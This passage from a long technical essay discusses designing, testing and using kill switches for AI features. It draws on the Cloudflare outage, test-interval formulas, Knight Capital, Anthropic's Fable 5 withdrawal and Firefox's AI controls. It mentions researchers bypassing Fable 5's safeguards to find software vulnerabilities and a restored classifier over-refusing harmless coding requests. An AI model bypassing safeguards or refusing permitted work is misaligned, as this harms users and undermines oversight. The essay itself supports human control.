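The help-desk company's switch acts on drafts, refunds, index rebuilds, stored notes and delegated tasks. Each of these can be idle, running, waiting for approval or waiting for a retry when someone uses the switch. That makes 20 combinations, or 40 if the company also tests shops that have opted out. An automated test can check all of them on every release, while a live drill can test a few different ones each time. The company should also test every program that reads the assistant's output, such as the ticket summariser, with the output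 missing.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches but makes the more general point that every feature added for reliability also adds complexity, and so new ways to fail. That is true, but in this case using the switch more cautiously would have had almost no downside. Changing every server at once is justified only in an emergency, and the testing tool was causing no harm, so the engineers could have turned it off on a few servers first and watched for a minute.

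Cloudflare says the programme it completed in spring 2026 would have prevented both this outage and the one in November. Most configuration changes now go out in stages through Snapstone, a system that monitors the effect of each change and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says Snapstone can handle control flags like the one involved on 5 December. If a program receives settings it cannot read, it should now keep using the last good ones. Where that isn't possible, the team responsible has decided in advance whether traffic should pass or stop.

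Cloudflare also turned its engineering standards into mandatory rules, and AI tools check every proposed code change against them. One rule requires programs to confirm that whatever they depend on is in the expected state, which the faulty code did not do. The company created backup ways to access 18 key services in an emergency, and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

This is Cloudflare's description of its own work. It includes the number of people in the drill but not what they found, how long each step took, or whether anyone has since tried the kill switch on every type of rule. A staged release would limit the damage from an untested type when the engineers have time to use one.

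Building something like Snapstone makes little sense for a small company. Gergely warns in *The Pulse* that staged configuration takes a lot of work and slows down every change, so it is worth doing mainly for mature systems where stability matters more than speed. When there is no emergency, the help-desk company can get much of the benefit by setting the flag on two servers before the other eighteen.

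### How often to test

Functional safety, a branch of engineering, deals with devices that may sit idle for years and must then work, such as a valve that shuts off a gas pipe. Its main standard, IEC 61508, has a formula for the average chance that such a device fails when someone needs it. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out the simplest form:

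chance of failure when needed ≈ L × T / 2

L is the number of times a year the switch breaks without anyone noticing, and T is the time between tests, in years. A breakage is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval.

Suppose the help-desk company releases 50 new versions a year and each has a 1% chance of breaking the switch. L is then 0.5.

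| Time between tests | Chance that the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 |
| Three months | 0.06 |
| One month | 0.021 |
| One week | 0.005 |

The formula gives a slightly high result for long test intervals because it also counts breakages of a switch that is already broken. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT), which gives 0.21 for yearly tests. The difference is negligible for monthly and weekly tests.

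A company can also use the formula to work out the test interval T from the chance of failure it will accept. If it will accept 2%, T is 2 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.08 years, or about a month. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that IEC 61511, a standard for the process industries, requires operators who follow it to set their test schedule by such a calculation.

HSE limits the simple formula to devices that are needed no more than about once a year, and advises testing much more often than real emergencies occur. Otherwise, people will usually discover a fault during an emergency rather than a test. The formula also assumes fast repairs. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* gives a fuller version, which adds the repair time to half the test interval. If the company tests monthly but takes two weeks to repair the faults it finds, the chance of failure rises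 from 0.021 to about 0.040.

The most doubtful assumption is that the test finds every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this "overly optimistic for many applications". Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, explain that the procedure or the instrument may be inadequate, or a realistic test may be too dangerous, such as starting a fire on an offshore platform to test a fire detector. A test can also introduce faults. At the help-desk company, for example, someone might reinstall the wrong credential after a drill.

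Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for an imperfect test splits the faults into two groups:

chance of failure when needed ≈ c × L × T / 2 + (1 − c) × L × T₂ / 2

Here c is the share of faults that the regular test can find, and T₂ is the time between more thorough examinations that find the rest. Suppose monthly drills can find 80% of the faults, and once a year an engineer traces every route to the supplier by hand and finds the others. The chance of failure is about 0.017 + 0.050 = 0.067, three times the figure for a perfect monthly test. Weekly drills would reduce it only to 0.054, and even constant drills could not bring it below 0.05.

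HSE's own example has the same pattern. A valve that the operator fully tests only every four years has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. Adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 1.5%, but running the partial test every hour would only lower it to 1.4%. Although HSE made these figures up for illustration, a company that already drills monthly would gain more from looking for faults its drill can't detect than from drilling weekly.

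### What a run of clean drills supports

The test-interval formula needs a value for L, which the company has to guess. A second calculation uses the drills the company has already done. If there have been no failures in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains this rule to surgeons who report operations without a single complication.

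If the switch fails in a share p of drills, the chance of n clean drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is about 3/n, this chance is 5%, so a clean record would be very unlikely if p were higher.

After 30 clean drills, the company can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 10%. To claim "below 1%", it would need about 300 clean drills, or nearly six years of weekly drills. The approximation is meant for 30 or more attempts, but the exact calculation also works for fewer. Four clean quarterly drills, a full year's worth under the shop's contract, rule out only failure rates above 53%.

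The same reasoning limits what the company can say about L. A year of monthly drills without a breakage supports only the claim that L is below three breakages a year. At three a year, monthly testing leaves a roughly 0.12 chance of failure, not 0.021. The table of test intervals is therefore useful for comparing schedules, but its figures are not measurements of the switch.

Faults that the drills can't detect also undermine this calculation. If the team notices only half of the failures that occur during its drills, 30 clean drills support a failure probability "below 20%". If the drills never include the conditions that trigger a particular fault, no number of them can put a limit on its probability. Thirty successful uses of Cloudflare's kill switch on "block" rules would have justified some confidence that it would work on the next "block" rule, but none that it would work on an "execute"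 rule.

The calculation also assumes that every drill tests the same switch under the same conditions. After 30 monthly drills, the oldest is two and a half years old, and the company has released 125 versions since. The company would probably learn more from ten drills at different hours, with different kinds of unfinished work, than from 30 identical ones, even though ten drills support a weaker statistical claim.

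### When to test again

Switches tend to break when something around them changes. Meza and colleagues report that the effect of Meta's switches can drift because its systems keep changing, so each team tests them in production at least once every three months. A company often knows when it has made a risky change, and it should then test straight away instead of waiting for the next regular test.

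| Change | What may break | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| New entry point, such as a mobile app or a button on another screen | The new code calls the model without reading the flag | Automated test of the new path, then a search for the planted phrase in the live system |
| New model | An agent may run for longer, call several tools at once or delegate more | Stop it in staging in the middle of realistic tasks |
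| New supplier | The old key no longer matters, and the new supplier may take longer to refuse a revoked one | Revoke a spare key and measure the delay |
| New client version, such as an updated phone app | The app may ignore the switch, or read it less often | Use the switch on the new version and on the oldest one still in use |
| New background job or tool | The job has its own schedule or credential | Run it by hand while the assistant is off |

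A new entry point is the easiest change to overlook, because the team that adds it may not know that a kill switch exists. The company can make its automated tests fail whenever a program calls the model but is not on the list of programs that obey the switch.

The client version matters most when part of the feature runs on users' devices. Meza and colleagues describe three ways of sending a changed switch setting to Meta's apps: silent notifications, which take around 30 minutes to reach all devices; ordinary settings updates, which happen every six hours; and emergency updates, which take a couple of minutes. If a new version of an app lost the emergency route, the switch would still work, but up to six hours late. A test that checked only whether the feature eventually stopped would not detect this delay.

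Changing the model doesn't affect the flag, so a company with a simple summariser can usually rely on its automated tests. Relying on them is riskier for the support assistant. Khan found that models rarely generated requests for several actions in one step, but a new model may behave differently from the ones Khan studied.

The company will not hear about every change. The supplier may update the model under the same name, the payment company may cache credentials for longer, and another team may begin using the assistant's key. Tests run after known changes can't catch these, so the company needs the quarterly drill even in quarters when it has changed nothing itself.

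## Deciding to use the switch and to turn the feature back on

A switch that works in every drill doesn't help the shops if the engineer watches wrong refunds go out for an hour without using it. This kind of failure may be common. Perez studied AI incidents and found 340 in which someone could have stopped the system but nobody did.

### How often people use a stop they have

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. He developed his coding rules on 80 incidents. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed these questions before coding began. He set the procedure for resolving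 disagreements after looking at those in a 200-incident preview, but before applying it to the whole set.

In 187 incidents AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop: one was possible, but the technology or the authority for it was missing | 632 |
| No stop: one was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A company withdrew or suspended the system | 76 |
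| A government or agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system acted in real time | 32 |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents. By these figures, a stop was available in about 580 incidents, and people or software used it in about 240 of those, or four in ten.

Technical cut-offs account for only 32 of the 241 stops, but this is not a count of kill switches, because the table would probably class an operator turning off a feature by hand as a company withdrawing its system. It classes Microsoft taking its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 that way.

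Of the 632 incidents in the first row, the authority was missing in 506 and the technology in 126. For agents alone, the authority was missing in 5 and the technology in 30. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so there is very little evidence about systems like the support assistant. Perez also did not register this breakdown in advance, and the overall split depends heavily on his decision to code deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

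The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second. Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The figure of 340 depends on the second judgement, which is less reliable because it is often hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one.

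The most serious limitation is that the database rarely includes stops that prevented harm. If the engineer turns the assistant off after three wrong refunds, newspapers won't report it. The study therefore can't show how often companies fail to stop faulty AI, and "four in ten" is probably too low. It does give many examples of people who had a way to stop a system and didn't use it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

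The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff had no procedure for stopping its faulty software, even though they could see that something was wrong. The software was not an AI feature, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

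Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

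On 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server read the reused flag, ran the old code, and kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customer orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

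Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alert. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. Stopping the router first would have made the mistaken rollback harmless.

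The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The firm had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

### Who may stop the assistant

Whoever is awake and likely to learn of the fault first should be able to stop the assistant. Besides the on-call engineer and each shop's administrator, the company could let the head of support turn off drafts, but not payments.

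Support staff and shoppers may notice a fault before the engineer does. Perez uses the term "epistemic standing" for the question of whose knowledge counts in a decision to stop. At Knight, the 97 e-mails in effect did not count. The help-desk company can give its customers some standing by alerting the engineer as soon as anyone reports a wrong refund, instead of leaving the report in a queue until morning.

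Letting everyone stop the system would remove that delay, but Perez points out that an unnecessary stop can do harm. On an escalator, for example, it can injure riders. He also warns that if a system obeys anyone who asks plausibly, people can take it over as easily as they can stop it. The switch should therefore check who is using it, and no text in a support ticket should be able to operate it, even if the writer claims to be the head of payments.

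### How much evidence is enough

Suppose that having the assistant off for an hour costs the shops $1,000 in extra work, and an unstopped fault would cost them $20,000 in the same hour. If the engineer uses the switch, they lose $1,000 whether or not the fault is real. If she waits, they lose an average of $20,000 × p, where p is the chance that the fault is real. Using the switch is cheaper when

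p > cost of being off / cost of an unstopped fault = 1,000 / 20,000 = 5%

This threshold is lower than most people would guess. Suppose only one alarm in ten is right. Using the switch for all ten alarms costs $10,000, and ignoring them all costs $20,000. She should therefore use the switch every time, even though nine of the ten stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If a manager criticises her for those nine, she will learn to delay using the switch.

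A cheap fallback lowers the threshold further.

| What "off" means for the shops | Cost per hour | Use the switch if the chance of a real fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A broken ticket screen | $5,000 | 25% |
| Staff write every reply themselves | $1,000 | 5% |
| Good stock answers, with extra staff available | $200 | 1% |

By comparison, the switch's reliability has little effect on the threshold. If the switch works only nine times in ten, the threshold rises from 5% to 5.6%.

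The formula leaves out the cost of turning the assistant back on. Suppose a restart costs $500, and the engineer could find out whether the fault is real by reading the payment log for five minutes. Over those five minutes, keeping the assistant off costs about $83, while leaving it on with a real fault costs about $1,667. Stopping first therefore wastes $583 if the alarm is false and saves $1,584 if it is real, so she should read the log first unless the chance of a real fault exceeds about 27%. If restarting cost nothing, the threshold would still be 5%. The company can make early stops easier to justify by keeping a replacement refund credential ready, which lowers the restart cost.

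The size of each loss is a guess, and the losses fall on different people. The shops pay for wrong refunds, while the help-desk company gets the complaints when the assistant is off. If the company counts only its own losses, it will wait too long to switch the assistant off.

Nobody can estimate a 5% chance reliably at two in the morning. The owner should do the calculation beforehand and turn it into a short list of signs, any one of which is enough:

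- refunds in the past ten minutes exceed three times the usual number for that hour
- two shops report the same fault
- the assistant has refunded a parcel that is still in transit

### When the trigger should be automatic

An automatic trigger makes sense when harm builds up faster than a person can respond, software can measure the warning sign, and a false stop does little harm. Refunds meet all three conditions. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it. The help-desk company could add a similar control that compares refunds with the parcels its shops have recorded as returned, and disables the refund tool after, say, ten mismatches in ten minutes. The company can tolerate many false alarms if an engineer checks each one promptly and restarting is easy.

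Drafts are less suitable because a count can't show whether a reply is misleading. A drop in the assistant's score on a fixed set of test tickets should alert a person, who can read some replies and decide whether to use the switch.

An attacker might also trigger a stop deliberately. With the refund tool, that would only create work for staff. But if a fraud filter lets all payments through when it is off, an attacker could trigger a stop and then steal. When that filter is stopped, the system should automatically use simple rules to hold suspicious payments.

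### One tool, one shop or everyone

The same threshold helps the engineer decide how widely to turn the assistant off. If wrong refunds appear at one shop, she should turn it off there immediately, since that costs about $3 an hour. She then has to consider whether the other 299 shops have the same fault. Both costs are roughly proportional to the number of shops, so the threshold for turning it off at the others is still 5%. Unless she has a good reason to think the fault is local, the chance that they share it is probably higher than that, and she should turn the assistant off everywhere, then restore each shop once she has ruled out the fault there.

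| Scope | When it fits | How it can be too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | All the harm passes through that tool | The assistant may still promise refunds in its drafts |
| One customer | The cause is local, such as one shop's damaged index | Other shops may have the fault without having noticed |
| One region | The fault began with a release that reached only that region | Traffic may move to another region that receives the same release |
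| Everyone | Several shops are affected, or nobody knows how far the fault extends | The fault may be in something shared with other features |

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A company can use a narrow scope only if its software can already tell who falls within it. Anthropic's software could not do this in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models.

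Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available because it could control access to each model separately.

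A user's location would not have been enough, since many foreign nationals live in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls to check nationality. For the help-desk company, collecting shoppers' passport details in case of such an order would be excessive. Being able to stop the assistant by shop, country, tool and model would cover most of its likely needs.

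Fable 5 went offline more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute. In *13th June 2026* (2026), he recorded that it was still answering just before 9:58 p.m. and had gone a minute later. Anthropic does not explain the delay in its posts. Accounts of the hours before the letter also differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models, while an official says the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade it.

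Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified a stop. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that one narrow bypass was not enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Under the decision rule, this amounts to arguing that the harm from leaving the model on was small and the harm from turning it off was enormous. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the letter gave no specific details that could be used to test it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi agreed that there had been no real bypass but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

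Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards.

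### What the withdrawal meant for products

Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had to replace it the same evening. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and kept the other Claude models available. Programs that called the model directly got a "not found" error with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. These programs would keep failing until a developer changed the model, unless someone had already written a fallback.

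A backup model is a better fallback here than on the night of the refunds, because the prompt and documents are sound and only the original model is unavailable. The help-desk company still has to test the backup model in advance, especially with the refund tool. If it hasn't, it can use the backup model for drafts and leave refunds to staff.

Fable 5 also behaved differently after it returned. Its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the service sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A product built on Fable 5 could therefore receive answers from two models. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal after the 19-day suspension. Companies should test a restored model as they would a new one, even if its name hasn't changed.

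### Conditions for turning the feature back on

None of the laws and standards Perez surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need, so the help-desk company must rely on the conditions in its own switch record.

Engineers can show that they have removed the cause by running the tickets that led to wrong refunds through the repaired assistant in staging. They should also run the same tickets through the faulty version, because if it now handles them correctly, the test has not reproduced the fault. If nobody can find the cause, the company may still be able to turn drafts back on while keeping the refund tool off.

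The record lets one person stop the assistant but requires two to approve a restart. The decision rule supports that difference because an hour's delay in restarting costs $1,000, while an hour of the same fault costs $20,000.

The company should first turn the assistant back on in a shop that had the fault, since testing it in a shop that never had the fault would provide little evidence about the repair. If 2% of answers were harmful before, the team needs to check about 150 new answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer if the rate hasn't changed. At 200 requests a minute across 300 shops, a single shop produces that many answers in just under four hours. A person has to read the answers and compare the refunds with the returned parcels, because the software that missed the fault the first time may miss it again. If all 150 answers are correct, the company can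 turn the assistant back on in thirty shops, then in the rest.

Pressure to restart the feature will grow as the backlog of refunds grows. If the backlog raises the cost of keeping the feature off from $1,000 to $3,000 an hour, the acceptable chance that the fault remains rises from 5% to 15%. Adding staff to clear the backlog reduces that pressure without lowering the standard for the repair.

The switch must also be ready to use again before the assistant restarts. The assistant returns with a new refund credential, so the owner must update the emergency instructions to name it. Otherwise, the next engineer to use the switch will revoke the old credential while refunds continue under the new one.

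## Why an off-switch is easier to verify than a settings page, and when it is not

Suppose a shop has turned the support assistant off, and its lawyers want proof that no model reads its customers' messages. The help-desk company could send a screenshot of the shop's settings page with "AI replies" unticked, or it could send the record of its September drill. The argument that the drill record is better evidence has five parts:

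1. An off-switch makes one claim, that the feature stops, and so predicts one observation. A settings page makes many claims.
2. A setting only records a requested state, and each part of the software has to read it and act on it. A switch at a shared enforcement point acts on every part at once.
3. Settings come in layers (the maker's default, the administrator's policy, the user's choice), and a reader has to know which layer wins.
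4. An update can add a feature that no existing setting covers.
5. A screenshot of a settings page proves only the requested state.

The Firefox web browser is a good test of this argument because it has a master off-switch on an ordinary settings page. Its maker, Mozilla, also publishes the browser's source code and most of its bug reports, so outsiders can compare the page with the code.

### What Firefox's AI controls promise

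Firefox users who wanted no AI once had to change nine hidden preferences, which turned off most of the AI but not all of it, according to Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI*. Mozilla put the controls in one place in version 148, released on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists the five features they covered at launch: translation of web pages, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, key points in link previews, and a chatbot in the sidebar. Each feature has its own menu, and a master switch called "Block AI enhancements" covers them all.

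Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines three states for a feature. "Available" means users can see and use it, and "Enabled" means they have opted in. "Blocked" means they can neither see nor use it, and Firefox has removed any model it downloaded for the feature. Mozilla also promises that the master switch will cover future generative features and that users' choices will persist across updates.

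The controls do not cover what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, meaning systems that classify, rank or personalise. Nor do they cover websites, search engines, or extensions that use outside AI services. A browser with everything blocked may therefore still use machine-learning models.

| State or promise | What a tester should observe | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The feature's button or menu item is visible | The feature is missing or can't be used |
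| Enabled | On first use, any local model downloads and the feature produces output | No output |
| Blocked | No button, menu item or prompt, and no model left on the disk | The feature still runs, or its model is still there |
| Future features blocked | After an update adds an AI feature, that feature is Blocked | The new feature is Available, or has no control |
| Choices survive updates | Every menu shows the same state before and after | Any menu has changed |
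| Traditional machine learning left out | No prediction | Nothing |

A tester should enable and use the feature before blocking it, because Firefox downloads a local model only when someone first uses the feature. If she starts with "Blocked" on a fresh copy, she will find no model, but there was none to remove. Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* explains where to see the models on the computer. She can check that the model is there after using the feature, as a positive control, then block the feature and look again.

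She should check the disk as well as the network. According to Mozilla's engineering documentation, Firefox looks for a saved copy of a model before it tries to download one, so a feature could run without downloading anything. But a missing model doesn't prove that a feature is Blocked, because returning a feature to "Available" also deletes its model, according to a comment in Mozilla's source code.

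Finally, she should note the Firefox version. In a support question headed *Searching "Block AI enhancements" or "AI controls" doesn't give any options*, a user complained that the help page described a switch their browser didn't have.

### How many claims there are to test

The settings for the five features have 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible combinations. Four features have three states each, and translation has two because it has no "Enabled" state in a copy of Mozilla's source code from April 2026. (This counts any choice of chatbot provider as "Enabled".) To show that everything can be off, a tester needs only one of these combinations, the one in which every feature is Blocked.

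The count matters only for a claim about every combination, such as "each feature does what its menu says, whatever the other menus say". Even then, if the features don't affect each other, she has only 14 states to check, two for translation and three for each of the others. Three sessions would cover them, since each session can test one state of every feature. If she suspects that two features interfere, about a dozen sessions would test every pair of states from different features.

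An off-switch is also more complicated than the argument suggests. The off state for the support assistant has eight lines, each checked by its own observation, and the switch has to work whatever the assistant is doing. Firefox's master switch also has to work from any of the 162 starting combinations. The difference in numbers is therefore small, and it mostly disappears when we verify the same claim for both controls, that everything is off.

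A missing toggle is a more serious problem, because testing the visible menus will not reveal it. In April 2026, Firefox let extensions use AI that the browser supplied, but this feature had no menu of its own because, according to a comment in the code, it was still a trial. Only the master switch turned it off. If one user set every menu to "Blocked" by hand and another used the master switch, their menus would look identical, but the first user's extensions would keep whatever access they had. This follows from the code, but a tester would still have to confirm it in a running browser.

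### Requests and barriers

When a user turns on the master switch, Firefox runs a separate blocking routine for each feature. In Mozilla's source code, the translation routine stores "blocked" under the new AI controls and turns off a separate preference for translation. It then shuts down the translation engine and deletes the downloaded files. The routine waits for these last two steps to end but doesn't check whether they succeeded, so in principle the settings page could show "Blocked" while a file remained on the disk.

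Every part of the browser that offers translation also has to respond to the off-switch. Mozilla's bug report on this work describes separate changes to the engine, the translation page, a shortcut and the right-click menu. Missing one of them would have left users a way to reach translation. An older preference, *browser.ml.enable*, had a similar gap. Users expected it to turn off all AI, but the chatbot stayed in the sidebar and the right-click menu, according to a Mozilla bug report by julienw, *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*.

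The help-desk company's gateway avoids this problem, but a kill switch that is only a flag has the same weakness as Firefox's master switch. A settings page can be as dependable as any kill switch if ticking the box makes a gateway block the calls.

US workplace safety law makes a similar distinction between requests and barriers. Under the lockout rule, before repairing a machine that could start up unexpectedly, a worker must secure an "energy isolating device", usually with a lock. The device must physically prevent energy from reaching the machine, as a disconnect switch or a line valve does. eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147* excludes push buttons, selector switches and similar controls. A button only signals a control circuit, and the machine stops only if that circuit works. According to J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, pressing an emergency stop normally isn't enough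 either, for the same reason.

Paragraph (d)(6) of the rule requires the worker to verify that the machine is isolated before starting work, even after using the isolating device. OSHA's *Standard Interpretations*, a list of the safety agency's answers to questions about its rules, includes one on whether an LED device is good enough for this check. When OSHA (1989) issued the rule, it forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths and 28,400 lost-workday injuries each year. That forecast shows how seriously the agency took the difference between a machine that someone has switched off and one that cannot start.

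Applied strictly to software, the rule would disqualify nearly every kill switch. The training company OSHAcademy lists programmable controllers (small industrial computers) among the devices that don't isolate a machine. The rule is more useful for ranking controls. The assistant's flag resembles a push button. Having the payment account refuse a revoked credential is closer to a disconnect switch, because it works regardless of what the assistant's program does. The one-cent trial order in the drill corresponds to the worker's check.

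### Which layer wins

Press reports disagree about the default, the first layer of Firefox's settings. TechSpot reported that all AI features in Firefox 148 are disabled by default. *Finally! Firefox Is Getting a Kill Switch for Its (Unwanted) AI Features* (Rudra, 2026) reported that the blocking switch is not on by default. Under Mozilla's definitions, features start as "Available" when the master switch is off, but the meaning of "Available" is less clear.

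*Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, by Mozilla product manager stef, tells users that an Available feature is visible but inactive, and that nothing runs or downloads until they opt in. But Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* says that people can see and use an Available feature. In the source code, "Available" restores the factory defaults, which may be on or off depending on how far Mozilla has rolled out the feature. Translation has no opt-in state.

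Rudra is therefore right about the switch. TechSpot's statement is too broad, although it may be true of features that wait for the user to opt in. A tester could settle this for any one version by installing a fresh copy and checking which features work before opting in to anything.

Employers control the next layer. Mozilla's *AIControls* describes a policy that an administrator can apply to every computer in an organisation. The policy sets a default for all AI features and can override it for individual features. The administrator can also lock a value so that users can't change it. In Mozilla's example, the default is "blocked" and locked, but translation is "available". An auditor who read only the default would wrongly conclude that the organisation had turned off all AI in its browsers.

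Older policies complicate this further. According to mkaply's bug report, *Introduce a new policy that maps directly to the AI controls*, the new policy overrides two earlier ones, for translation and generative AI, and the earlier generative AI policy didn't control the master switch. Under that policy, the switch could look off while an administrator had blocked the features below it.

*Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*, a bug report by sopsal, describes what happened when testers applied a policy that turned off every AI feature it could in a test version of Firefox 148. The control for tab suggestions appeared as disabled, while the controls for translation and key points vanished. No policy could block image descriptions in PDFs at the time, but the new policy can. Firefox also hides some controls in languages or regions where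 it doesn't offer the feature, so a missing control could mean either that an administrator had blocked the feature or that the browser never offered it.

The user's choice has the lowest priority. According to Mozilla's source code, a user's attempt to block a feature does nothing when a policy manages that feature, though the menu is greyed out to show why. Without a policy, the user can turn on the master switch and then make a single feature available again. A report that "the master switch is on" therefore doesn't prove that every feature is off.

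Turning the master switch off can also undo earlier choices. In the April 2026 code, this makes every feature Available unless it is Enabled, including any that the user had blocked individually. If a user blocked the chatbot in March, turned on the master switch in April and turned it off in May, the chatbot would be available again. Firefox also requires confirmation to block AI but not to allow it again, which is the reverse of what an emergency stop needs.

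Kill switches have layers too, but the help-desk company combines its three with a logical "and", so the feature runs only if all three are on. An auditor who has seen the operator's switch work therefore doesn't need to know how the shop and the user have set theirs. In Firefox, one layer can re-enable what another has disabled, so she has to know how every layer is set. The company would lose this advantage if it let an administrator's "on" override a user's "off".

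### What an update can add

Firefox's AI controls covered five features at launch. By September 2026 the administrator's policy covered six, according to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*, and Mozilla's current documentation lists eight. The additions are Smart Window, speech recognition, and custom widgets that AI generates.

These additions allow a partial test of Mozilla's promise about future features. A tester could install version 148, turn on the master switch, update the browser and check whether the three new features are Blocked. If they all are, the promise has held so far, but three successes rule out only failure rates above 63%, by the same calculation that applies to clean drills. Nobody can test the promise for a feature that doesn't exist yet. Mozilla might also decide that a new feature counts as traditional machine learning,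 which the promise wouldn't cover.

An administrator can lose coverage without changing anything. Suppose that in September she blocked all six features by name but set no default. According to Mozilla's documentation, all other AI features then keep their usual behaviour, so her policy wouldn't block the widgets when they arrived. The damage would be limited, because users have to opt in to the widgets through Firefox's page for experimental features. If she had set the default to "blocked", the policy would have covered the widgets too.

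Her policy may not reach phones either. eWeek found no documented equivalent for Android or iOS. The bug report by matt-tighe, *Move AI Controls into Nightly*, shows that AI controls reached the Android test version only with Firefox 151. A company that says it has blocked AI in Firefox may therefore have blocked it only on its laptops.

An operator's flag can miss new features in the same way. A gateway does better if it refuses every model call that isn't on an approved list, because a new feature then stays off until someone adds it to the list.

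### What a screenshot proves, and Rodriguez v. Google

A settings page usually shows stored values, so a screenshot is evidence only of what someone asked for, and it may be poor evidence even of that. According to a Mozilla release note, a bug kept Firefox's preferences page from correctly showing the status of one administrator policy. The policy covered changes that Mozilla makes to the browser between updates, not AI, but the same fault could affect any setting.

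A setting can also show its stored value correctly and still mislead people, as it did in *Rodriguez v. Google*, a case about data collection rather than an AI feature. Google accounts have a Web & App Activity setting, with an additional control, which the court calls sWAA, for activity on sites, apps and devices that use Google's services. People who had turned sWAA off sued because Google kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. Google used the anonymised data commercially.

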